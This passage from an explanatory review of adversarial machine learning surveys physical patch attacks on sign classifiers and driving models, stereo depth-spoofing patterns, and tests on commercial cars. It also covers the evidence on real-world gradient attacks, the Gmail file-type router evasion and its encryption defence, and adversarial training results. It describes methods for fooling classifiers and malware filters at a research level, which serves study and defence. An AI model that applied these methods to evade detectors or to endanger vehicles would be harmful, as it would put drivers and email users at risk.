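EOT isn't guaranteed to work outside the simulated range. The turtle worked partly because a rough simulation was good enough and the researchers had full access to the model. They made only two physical objects, so the 82% and 59% rates are weak evidence of how often the method would work on others. In simulation, 200 combinations of object and target class averaged 83.4%, but some were far below that.

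### Why patches can be conspicuous

An attacker in the physical world can't add faint noise to the whole picture, because he doesn't control the background. He can control one region, such as a poster or a sticker, and change it as much as he likes. The picture that reaches the model is then

x′ = x · (1 − m) + δ · m

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel, m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and δ is the pattern in the region, known as an adversarial patch. The limit on how far each pixel can move has gone, and a limit on area has replaced it.

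A patch can change a model's output as much as faint noise over the whole picture. In a linear model whose weights are all the same size, moving every pixel by 16/255 shifts the score about as much as moving an eighth of the pixels by half the brightness range. The larger change to each pixel also stands out more from camera noise, so it is more likely to reach the model intact.

Tom Brown and colleagues used EOT to compute a patch that *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) describes as working on any input, in any position, and leading to a class chosen in advance. Such a patch suits an attacker who can't know what else will be in view.

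People can see a patch, so it has to look harmless or go unnoticed. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made black and white stickers for a stop sign. The stickers resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. Their method also averages over conditions, but it uses both photographs of real signs and simulated changes, because they thought simulation alone might miss some physical effects.

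The researchers had full access to two small classifiers they had built: LISA-CNN, trained on 17 kinds of American sign, and GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. They wanted the classifiers to label the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance, up to 40 feet away, then filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and tested every tenth frame.

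| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success, still photographs | Success, video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |

All five failures of the written graffiti were at 10 feet or less, by which point a car should already be braking.

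For these results, the researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, but a car has to find the sign by itself. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen class 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

### The dispute over moving cameras

Jiajun Lu and colleagues doubted that sign attacks would work on a moving car. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), they claimed in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that changing physical conditions made such examples no concern for object detection in autonomous vehicles.

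Lu and colleagues then tested the sticker signs on two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The signs fooled neither. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, but a detector has to search the whole scene and draw its own box, which it places imprecisely. To fool a detector, a pattern would have to work across different box positions as well as changes of size, angle and light, and they saw no evidence that such patterns existed. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had set out to attack classifiers and had left detectors for later work.

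Within two months, the sceptics themselves provided the evidence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) built physical objects that fooled both detectors, though only with large perturbations. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), altered stop signs fooled Faster R-CNN, but the researchers admitted that a person would probably notice the changes, even if they still recognised the sign. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method to make a detector miss a stop sign, or detect one where there was only an inconspicuous sticker.

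The claim that moving viewpoints protect detectors was wrong, although viewpoint changes do defeat faint perturbations. The attacks that succeeded needed conspicuous ones. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the sticker signs count as "small" changes only under the L0 norm.

An attack that fools a self-driving car's object detector may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss the target object more than 70% of the time could fail to change the whole system's behavior. The car also tracks objects over time, plans a path and controls the steering, and any of these stages may keep a detection error from affecting its driving.

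### Steering a car along a chosen route

Some newer driving models use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path, which gives an attacker a more direct way to influence the car. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this to redirect a car to a destination the attacker chose while it continued to drive normally. Earlier attacks mostly aimed to cause a crash or a brief swerve.

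The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of his car. Before setting out, he computes a patch for each of five steering directions, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. He trains the patches against the background and sensor changes that weaken them most, whereas EOT optimises the average result. On the road, he watches through a rear camera and switches patches when the victim strays from the route he wants it to take. In the main tests, he knows the parameters of the victim's model or has a similar model, but he can't see the victim's outputs or planned route.

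Sun and colleagues define three main measures:

- Hijacking success rate is the share of trials in which the victim gets within a small radius of the attacker's destination, for example 6 metres, before a time limit such as 10 minutes.
- Hijacking compliance rate is the farthest distance the victim travels along the attacker's route, divided by the length of that route.
- Steering compliance rate is the share of patch changes after which the victim's steering, averaged over half a second, shifts in the intended direction.

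The main experiment took place entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacked models were SimLingo, which combines a vision model with a language model, and TCP, which uses a convolutional network. Each of 13 ordinary routes had three hijacked versions, in which the attacker wanted a different turn at one, two or three intersections.

| Intersections | SimLingo: hijacking success | SimLingo: hijacking compliance | TCP: hijacking success | TCP: hijacking compliance |
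|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 95.4% | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 93.7% | 11 of 13 | 91.5% |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 85.1% | 10 of 13 | 87.3% |
| All | 34 of 39 | 91.4% | 34 of 39 | 92.9% |

Steering compliance was only 73.3% for SimLingo and 77.9% for TCP, compared with the roughly 50% that random changes of direction would give. Individual patches are therefore fairly unreliable, and much of the attack's success probably comes from watching the victim and correcting it, which a sticker on a sign can't do. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the surroundings, including simulator crashes, traffic lights that separated the two cars and roads too narrow for the manoeuvre.

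On one route, they tried 14 combinations of weather and light, and the victim followed the whole route in 11. In the other three, heavy rain blurred the patch twice and a reflection of the low sun changed its colours once. The hijacked cars braked hard less often than unattacked cars on the same routes, and ran no red lights. They failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs, because they stopped behind the attacker's car but not again at the line.

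The evidence that patches transfer from one model to another is narrow. Patches computed on one version of TCP guided a second version along the full length of all four routes tested. They guided a third version along the full length of two routes and along 89% and 79% of the other two. The versions differ in their later layers and training, but all use the same type of image network, ResNet-34, which makes transfer easier. Sun and colleagues report no test in which patches made for TCP steered SimLingo, or the reverse.

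The physical test was much simpler than the simulation. The victim was a small model car on indoor tracks, driven by TCP over a wireless link and always instructed to go straight. A phone on a second model car displayed the patches. In the first setting, the left patch produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees left, and the right patch 13.1 degrees right. In the second, the right patch produced 10.0 degrees right. Steering compliance was 83.3% and 100%. The runs lasted under 20 seconds and included no intersections or competing destination, so they show that a patch on a screen can steer a physical car, but not that it can divert the car to a different destination.

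A patch can affect driving without giving the attacker this kind of control. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on recorded drives with a different type of planner. On one recording, the collision rate for two models rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but the rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at zero. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants a crash, but it wouldn't let them send the car to a chosen place.

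### Stripes that distort distance

Attackers can also make a vehicle misjudge distance, without changing what it thinks an object is. Some vehicles estimate depth with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted:

depth = focal length × distance between cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. Now suppose the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. Shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all line up stripes with stripes, so the software could equally well conclude that the object is 15, 10 or 7.5 metres away. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

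C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the mismatch between the two pictures at point x for a shift d, s is the distance after which the pattern repeats, and n is any whole number.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the patterned vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The same weakness appeared in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern could be enough to exploit it. Patterns can also make an obstacle seem farther away, which is more dangerous for the autonomous vehicle.

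The announcement gives no success rates. Other results suggest that repetition alone is unreliable. In one *DepthVanish* test, a plainly repeated patch 7 metres away was estimated to be 7.1 metres away. Adding regular gaps between the repeated textures made the patches in *DepthVanish* far more effective. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) likewise identifies dense gaps, repeated blocks and sharp detail as the features that matter, and tests them with cameras on a real vehicle. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a pattern covering an entire object made it blend into the background, so the driving software missed it.

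If simple patterns work across systems, an attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or a surrogate model. Rampazzi points out that the same effect may occur without an attacker, since an ordinary fence can cause it.

### Tests on commercial cars

Several teams have reported attacks on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, in real driving conditions. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane towards oncoming traffic. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible on one system, but they don't measure how often attacks work in general.

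In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign recognition in four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from a different popular brand, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. They recreated three published attacks that hide signs from detectors, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two surrogate models. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

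Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The original paper for one of the attacks reported that it worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

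Part of the explanation may be that cars remember signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If it works with probability f in each of m separate moments, the chances of success are

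hiding a real sign: fᵐ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If both attacks fool the detector in half of the frames (f = 0.5) and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. With full access to the detector, a version of this formula reduced the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers from 56.8% to 6.6%.

Memory can't explain everything, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and both successes were against a car that did. Some of the attacks must simply have failed to transfer. The tests may also have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road, because the cars drove at 5 mph. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at that speed and about 2 seconds at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would keep it hidden for the whole 30 metres about 25% of the time at 5 mph and 81% of the time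 at 30 mph.

The commercial tests covered only attacks that hide real signs, but attacks that make a car detect fake ones may be the greater risk. Using six research models, Wang, Xie and colleagues estimated that one method would succeed 12.4% of the time at hiding signs and 64.2% of the time at faking them, after allowing for a car's memory of signs it has detected. The three cars with such a memory remembered a real sign after seeing it for one second, so a fake sign might need to fool the detector only briefly.

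## Do attackers use these methods against deployed systems?

Criminals constantly design inputs to get past deployed models, but there is very little public evidence that they compute those inputs with gradients. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known account of this gap between research and practice. It followed a 2022 research seminar where several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at companies such as Meta and Norton, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then looked at three cases from industry.

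### Three cases from industry

The first case is a phishing detector deployed by a security company. It used deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, it could not classify some 9,000 samples with high confidence, so human experts had to check them. Apruzzese and colleagues manually examined such pages to find out what had made them hard to classify.

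The vast majority of the phishing pages that evaded the detector were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks, such as writing a company's logo in capitals or in a different font, which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the detector. Such a page is an adversarial example in the broad sense, but Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used gradients to make one.

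However, the sample contains only pages near the detector's decision boundary. The experts would not have seen a phishing page that the detector classified as legitimate with high confidence, which is the kind of error Biggio and Roli's sensible attacker aims for. The result is therefore good evidence about what most phishers do, but weaker evidence that no skilled minority computes its pages.

The second case is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including long series of queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so spammers may not know which of their actions led to detection, or whether a model was involved.

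If each of four layers stops half of the spam that reaches it, about 6% gets through. An attack that always fooled the last layer but had no effect on the others would raise this to only 12.5%, even though its success rate in a test of the last layer alone would be 100%.

The third case is a contest, the 2021 MLSEC anti-phishing challenge. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose inner workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the four leading teams to submit its solutions. The third-placed team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. A criminal might well prefer to make 288 more queries and finish sooner.

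Research papers rarely measure how much money or working time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted people's working time. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, told researchers in an online discussion that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than computing the adversarial example.

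### How much access do outsiders have?

Most attacks in the research literature require either the target model's parameters or repeated access to its outputs. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry whether outsiders could get either. Only 4.1% described a system that would allow a white-box attack, where a third party can obtain the model and also submit inputs to it, while 34.6% described one that would allow a black-box attack. Another 7.4% described systems that let outsiders submit inputs but not see the model or its outputs, so an attacker would have to find adversarial examples on a different model and hope they transfer.

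The next table shows how many queries the respondents' systems allow. The last column sorts 11 published black-box attacks by the fewest queries each needed in experiments.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
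| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Companies seem to allow either very few queries or unlimited queries, while researchers have mostly worked on attacks that need a number in between. An attack that needs a few hundred queries fails against a system that allows only 100. It works against a system with no limit, but so would an attack that needs far more queries. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries. The label-only version of NES would need a system with no query limit or an unusually high one.

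These figures are self-reported, come mostly from Europe and North America, and have a margin of error of about six percentage points. They cover only the access that practitioners know about. They also don't account for the 48.1% of respondents who take somebody else's model and train it further. If that model is public, an attacker can exploit the shared pretraining, as in the tests on deepfake detectors.

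More than half of the survey's respondents work with inputs of only 10 to 1,000 features, which favours the defender. In the earlier linear model, a computed perturbation was 388 times as strong as random noise on a colour photograph. With 100 features the factor is only 10, so attackers have less to gain from computing the perturbation.

An attacker may have to break into a system to get the access that a paper assumes. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, illustrate this with a 2023 paper from a leading security conference. In that paper, a hospital uses a model to flag staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who has full access to the model and hides one improper request among others that look normal. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues ask how a nurse would get this access when the IT department presumably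 runs the model, and how she would keep her queries to it secret.

She would also need to know which records her colleagues had opened. With the complete log, the attack hid the improper request 77% of the time and the covering requests 100% of the time. With 30% of the log, these rates were 70% and 25%. An average week's log contains 82,498 requests, so even 30% of it is about 24,700. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, and knew of ten requests for each would know of only 1,400. Somebody in the IT department might see the entire log, but that person could probably bypass the detector.

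*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) makes the same point about white-box attacks in general. An intruder who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's written record. A malware author can disguise a program's contents with ready-made "packing" tools and needs no machine learning. The paper also cites tests in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of the victim model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge.

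### Network intrusion detection

The textbook attacks are much less suited to some kinds of input than to pictures. A network intrusion detection system, for example, monitors traffic and alerts administrators to attacks. Versions that use machine learning usually summarise each connection, called a flow, as a list of features such as its duration, the number of packets and the average gap between them. They then classify that list instead of the raw traffic.

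elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which they revised in March 2026, point out that most published attacks change this list of features directly. An outsider can't do that. He can only change the packets he sends, and then the detector's own software computes the features from them.

The features also depend on one another. Suppose a flow has 11 packets and lasts 2 seconds, so the average gap is 0.2 seconds. A gradient attack might find that the flow would pass as harmless if it lasted 2.2 seconds with an average gap of 0.18. Two pixels in a picture can change independently, but these two features must satisfy

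average gap = duration / (number of packets − 1)

which would take 13.2 packets. The attacker can send 13 and get close. But this changes the packet count and probably the number of bytes as well, and those changes may make the flow look more suspicious. elShehaby and Matrawy call such unplanned changes side-effect features.

Attackers have little freedom to change some features of network traffic. A flag is either 0 or 1, and some protocol numbers have no meaning. Other features describe the replies of the machine under attack, which the attacker doesn't control. A wrong value in a packet's header may cause the receiving computer to discard the packet, and changing the packet's contents may disable the attack it carries. Studies of altered traffic seldom check whether it can still do harm.

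A simpler problem for query attacks is that the detection system sends its alerts to the administrators, so the attacker gets no scores, and not even the single label that the Boundary Attack needs. Some papers therefore assume that the attacker has taken control of the detection system. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that an attacker with this much power could just try variations until one passed, and that the problem would no longer be one of machine learning. Transfer is still possible, but the attacker has to guess which features the victim model uses and how its software computes them, whereas someone attacking an image classifier at least knows that their own model and the victim's both start from pixels.

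*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, May 2026) restates the case that gradient attacks are a powerful research tool but not particularly practical in network intrusion detection. It describes blind changes as the most realistic threat. In a blind change, the attacker alters the traffic without any knowledge of the model or feedback from it, so the results are erratic, but trying it takes almost no effort.

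In their own experiments, elShehaby and Matrawy nevertheless give the attacker the model's parameters and direct control of its features, which they say they chose deliberately as the worst case. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks. With the largest changes to the input, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on a network with one hidden layer and 30 features, and more than half the time on deeper networks trained on adversarial examples. This comparison may overstate the small network's robustness, because they attribute part of its advantage to gradient masking and all three of their attacks, FGSM and two iterated versions of it, rely on the gradient. An attack that doesn't use the gradient, such as Square Attack, would be a better test.

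The argument that these attacks are impractical assumes that the attacker doesn't know the detector. That seems safe for a system a company built for itself, but less so for a commercial product, which an attacker may be able to buy and experiment on in private. elShehaby and Matrawy answer that customers set up such products differently, and they report that regular retraining on recent traffic also made gradient attacks less effective. Different setups and retraining would hinder an attacker, but he could still practise on a near copy.

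### The Gmail case

Gmail's malware protection used to depend partly on Magika, a model that identifies file types and that anyone could download. Running the most thorough malware scanners on every attachment would take too long and cost too much, so Gmail first checks for known malware and then sends each file to a scanner that specialises in its type. Magika helped to choose that scanner. Nasr and colleagues realised that an attacker who fooled Magika wouldn't have to fool the right scanner, because the file would go to one designed for a different file type.

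Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, the middle and the end. Google had published the model, and Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail used the same version. They sent test files through Gmail, and the results matched the public model's. The two models did have identical parameters at the time, so an outsider could attack a production system with full access to one of its models.

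They first tried to fool Magika by itself. When they could change any bytes, even if this broke the file, changing five was enough for about 90% of files. They then changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works. Across seven common formats, including PDF, Word documents and ZIP archives, changing 13 of these bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, fooled it in 90% of cases. With no limit on how many of these bytes they could change, they always succeeded.

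The 90% success rate measures only how often the router, Magika, put files in the wrong category, not how many would have reached an inbox. Nasr and colleagues also did not check every misclassified file to confirm that its malicious functions still worked.

They tested the whole pipeline as a proof of concept with a single malicious PDF, which they sent to a second account of their own with Gmail's permission. Gmail delivered it. They had picked a file that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, so that the first check wouldn't stop it. They also had to get around simpler rules about file names and formats, so the PDF arrived without its usual extension. It opened normally on one version of Linux, but on some other systems the recipient would have had to rename it first. This single delivery proves that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

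Even so, this is the best evidence that a computed attack can be worth the effort for a criminal. Anyone can send an email, and many file formats allow many harmless changes. Most importantly, the usual alternative is to disguise the malware itself from a specialised scanner, which Nasr and colleagues describe as laborious. An attacker might not have needed the gradient. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that he could try random changes on his own copy of the model and keep the best ones, which is similar to their method but less guided.

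### How Gmail's defence works

Keeping the production model's parameters secret made attacks less successful but didn't prevent them. Nasr and colleagues trained a new model in the same way with a different random start. With ten changed bytes, adversarial examples built on one such model fooled another 35% of the time, far less often than with full access. The success rate rose when the attacker trained more of these surrogate models and attacked them all together. Changing the production model's architecture, or which bytes it reads, also made the attack harder, but didn't stop an attacker who could train many surrogates.

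Training on adversarial examples made models less accurate on ordinary files. A model trained to withstand changes of up to ten bytes classified 97% of these files correctly, compared with 99% before, which means 20,000 more errors per million files. A model trained to withstand changes of up to 15 bytes was less than 90% accurate. Nearly every attack succeeded if it changed more bytes than the model was trained to withstand.

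The defence they chose uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles data in 16-byte blocks with a secret key, over ten or more rounds of replacing, moving and mixing bytes. The defended model applies a single round to each file before classifying it, and was trained on files scrambled with the same key. The same 16 bytes always give the same scrambled block, so the model can still learn which blocks are typical of a PDF.

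An attacker without the key can't tell how his changes will alter the model's input. Suppose changing a byte from 65 to 66 makes "PDF" less likely on his surrogate. Under the surrogate's key, those values might be scrambled to 12 and 201, but under Gmail's key they might become 90 and 33, which the victim model may treat quite differently. In a standard AES round, changing one byte also alters four bytes of the result, so the attacker can't adjust the model's inputs one at a time. More rounds would hide more, but they would also make two nearly identical files look unrelated. When Nasr and colleagues tried more rounds, the model's accuracy fell sharply. One round takes less than a microsecond per file.

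The attacker may know everything about the defence except the key. In the test, the attacker trained 512 surrogate models, each with a different key, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack on the defended model succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail, and its production model no longer matches the public one.

The encryption accounts for only part of the drop from 90% to 20%. The attacker had the parameters in the 90% case but not in the 20% case, and withholding them explains some of the difference. The encryption contributes by stopping the attacker from making up for the missing parameters with a large collection of surrogate models.

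A criminal is also not limited to 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues say that most common binary formats leave room for more than 1,000, and that making a large number of changes, even random ones, can still mislead the defended model. They also expect the defence to fail against an attacker who obtains the key or makes enough queries. A malware author can open a Gmail account, send files to himself and see which arrive. If each of ten files had an independent 20% chance of fooling the router, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would succeed. He would still have to get past the other checks, and Google might notice his attempts.

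Nasr and colleagues wanted the router to stop being the weakest part of the system, a more modest aim than building a model nobody can fool. Magika's designers had never claimed it could withstand attacks, and had invited people to look for adversarial examples. Gmail adopted it because it recognised many file types more accurately than older tools, and the malware scanners then depended on it. Testing the scanners separately would not have revealed the problem, because each scanner could work as designed and still miss a file it never received.

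### Documented incidents

Many entries in lists of real attacks on machine learning are demonstrations. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real or practical cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some took place only in academic settings. In others, researchers attacked a real product without meaning harm, or the attack made little sense for anyone with a real goal. One of the eight is a printed patch, worn on a hat, that stops software from recognising the wearer's face. Raff and colleagues remark that any human observer who sees the patch can also tell that the wearer is trying to hide.

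Cylance, an antivirus product that uses machine learning, is a more serious case. Outsiders studied a copy and found a list of features that the model treated as signs of a trustworthy program. When they added text from this list to malicious files, the files passed as harmless. The method doesn't require gradients and is similar to how spammers pad messages with innocent words. Criminals would have had good reason to use it, but it may never have been used outside the test. Raff and colleagues class the case as a vulnerability that a third party reported to the company. They think it is one of the few cases where a robust model is necessary, because anyone can install an antivirus product on their own computer and study it.

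PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, copied from MITRE ATLAS, reports adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector and classes the case as an actual incident. It probably describes the same detector as the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, since the entry is dated December 2022, the month they first released the paper. If so, the "adversarial examples" are the pages with old tricks, and the record doesn't contradict the paper because it uses the term in its broad sense.

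Evasion in that broad sense does happen. Grosse and colleagues refer to an earlier survey in which practitioners reported attempts to evade their models. Evidence of computed attacks is still missing. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that there were very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to cause a specific harm, and they named none. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy wrote that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

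### Why are so few cases known?

Attackers may have easier options than computing adversarial examples. This explanation has the most direct support, because people succeeded without gradients in the phishing, contest and malware-packer cases. Nasr and colleagues call it the most common answer. Their own case also fits, since they looked for a system where the computed attack was easier and found one whose designers had published the model.

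Computed attacks may also go unnoticed. An investigator who finds 13 odd bytes in a file's comment can't tell from the bytes whether they came from a gradient method, a random search or a person. If a detector confidently accepts a phishing page, the page doesn't reach an expert for review. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that proving the absence of such attacks is close to impossible, and call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after the fact. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how detectable an attack on their systems would be, from 1 to 100. The answers were spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers could draw no conclusion from them.

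A company that does notice an attack may keep quiet about it. Outsiders know about the Gmail weakness because the people who found it worked with Google and had permission to publish. If a criminal had found it first, the criminal would have said nothing, and Google could have fixed it without announcing it.

The lack of known cases is decent evidence against widespread use, but very weak evidence against occasional use by a few capable groups. Suppose a company recognises a computed attack 5% of the time and publishes 10% of the attacks it recognises. These rates are invented, but they don't seem absurdly low. Each attack then has a 0.5% chance of becoming known. The chance that no attack has become known is 61% after 100 attacks (0.995¹⁰⁰) and below 1% after 1,000.

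The distinction between guessing and computing is also not always clear. A spammer who sends many versions of a message, sees which ones get through and varies those is running a crude query attack. Square Attack works on the same principle, but more systematically. Because the spammer never uses a gradient, he would leave no trace of one, and a filter that can withstand only gradient attacks would not stop him.

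## How much can defences raise the attacker's cost?

An attacker with full access can fool an ordinary image classifier on almost every picture. Against the best-defended models, the same attacker now fails on most pictures, and an attacker without the parameters usually fails on about nine in ten or more. These defences work only against small changes to the picture, and they make models more expensive to train and usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Other defences leave the model as it is and limit what the attacker can see, how often he can try, or how well he can predict the output.

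### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples that the training program computes against it as it goes along. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, call this arguably the only reliable defence, although it comes with no guarantee. They give the usual formula, which Mądry and colleagues made popular:

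min over θ of Σ [ max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ], where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The maximum is the attacker's part: find the change within the budget that makes the loss L as high as possible. The minimum is the trainer's part: adjust the parameters θ to lower that worst-case loss, added up over all the training pictures. Training programs approximate the attacker's part with a few steps of PGD:

1. Take a batch of training pictures.
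2. Run PGD on each picture against the current model.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
4. Move on to the next batch and compute new adversarial examples, because the model has changed.

For the three-pixel cat, the "cat" score leads the "dog" score by 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the worst change reduces this lead by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, so the model answers "dog". Doubling every score would lower the ordinary loss, but it would double both the lead and the reduction, so the model would still answer "dog". The trainer has to find parameters that give a large lead while keeping the slopes (here 3, −2 and 1) small.

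Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The four ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained on examples generated with three-step PGD, so each update took roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary one. With ten steps, it would take eleven times as much.

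The model also can't rely on any pattern that an attacker could reverse within the budget, such as the faint checkerboard in the cat pictures. This may be partly why robust models make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models were 8.5 to 20 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than ordinary models of the same architecture.

### The best scores so far

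RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models, tests each model with AutoAttack and ranks it by the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other reliable attack has produced. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results with a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Synthetic training pictures | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
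| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2021 with synthetic pictures | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Best of 2023 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best overall, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model is only about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary pictures than the undefended one. But it is a much larger network, and its designers added 300 million synthetic pictures to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10's training set.

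AutoAttack fools this model on 21% of the pictures it would otherwise get right. An attacker with full access who must use one particular picture therefore fails about four times in five. If he can choose among five random pictures, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will work.

ImageNet scores use a smaller budget, 4/255. Swin-L, a large transformer and the strongest model Djilani and colleagues tested, keeps about 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the models in *VanillaBench* range from 26% to 64%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous record by 11.4 percentage points with a giant model and web-scale training data. If that record was about 59.6%, the new one is about 71%.

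Some scores still overstate robustness. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. Boytsov and colleagues deliberately built a more extreme case. They put a denoising network in front of a classifier and trained it briefly, which masked the gradient. They then combined three such models and had a randomly chosen one answer each query. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the combination kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for it. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but a company testing its own defence could easily trust such a score, because AutoAttack's only warning is easy to miss.

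### Proofs instead of tests

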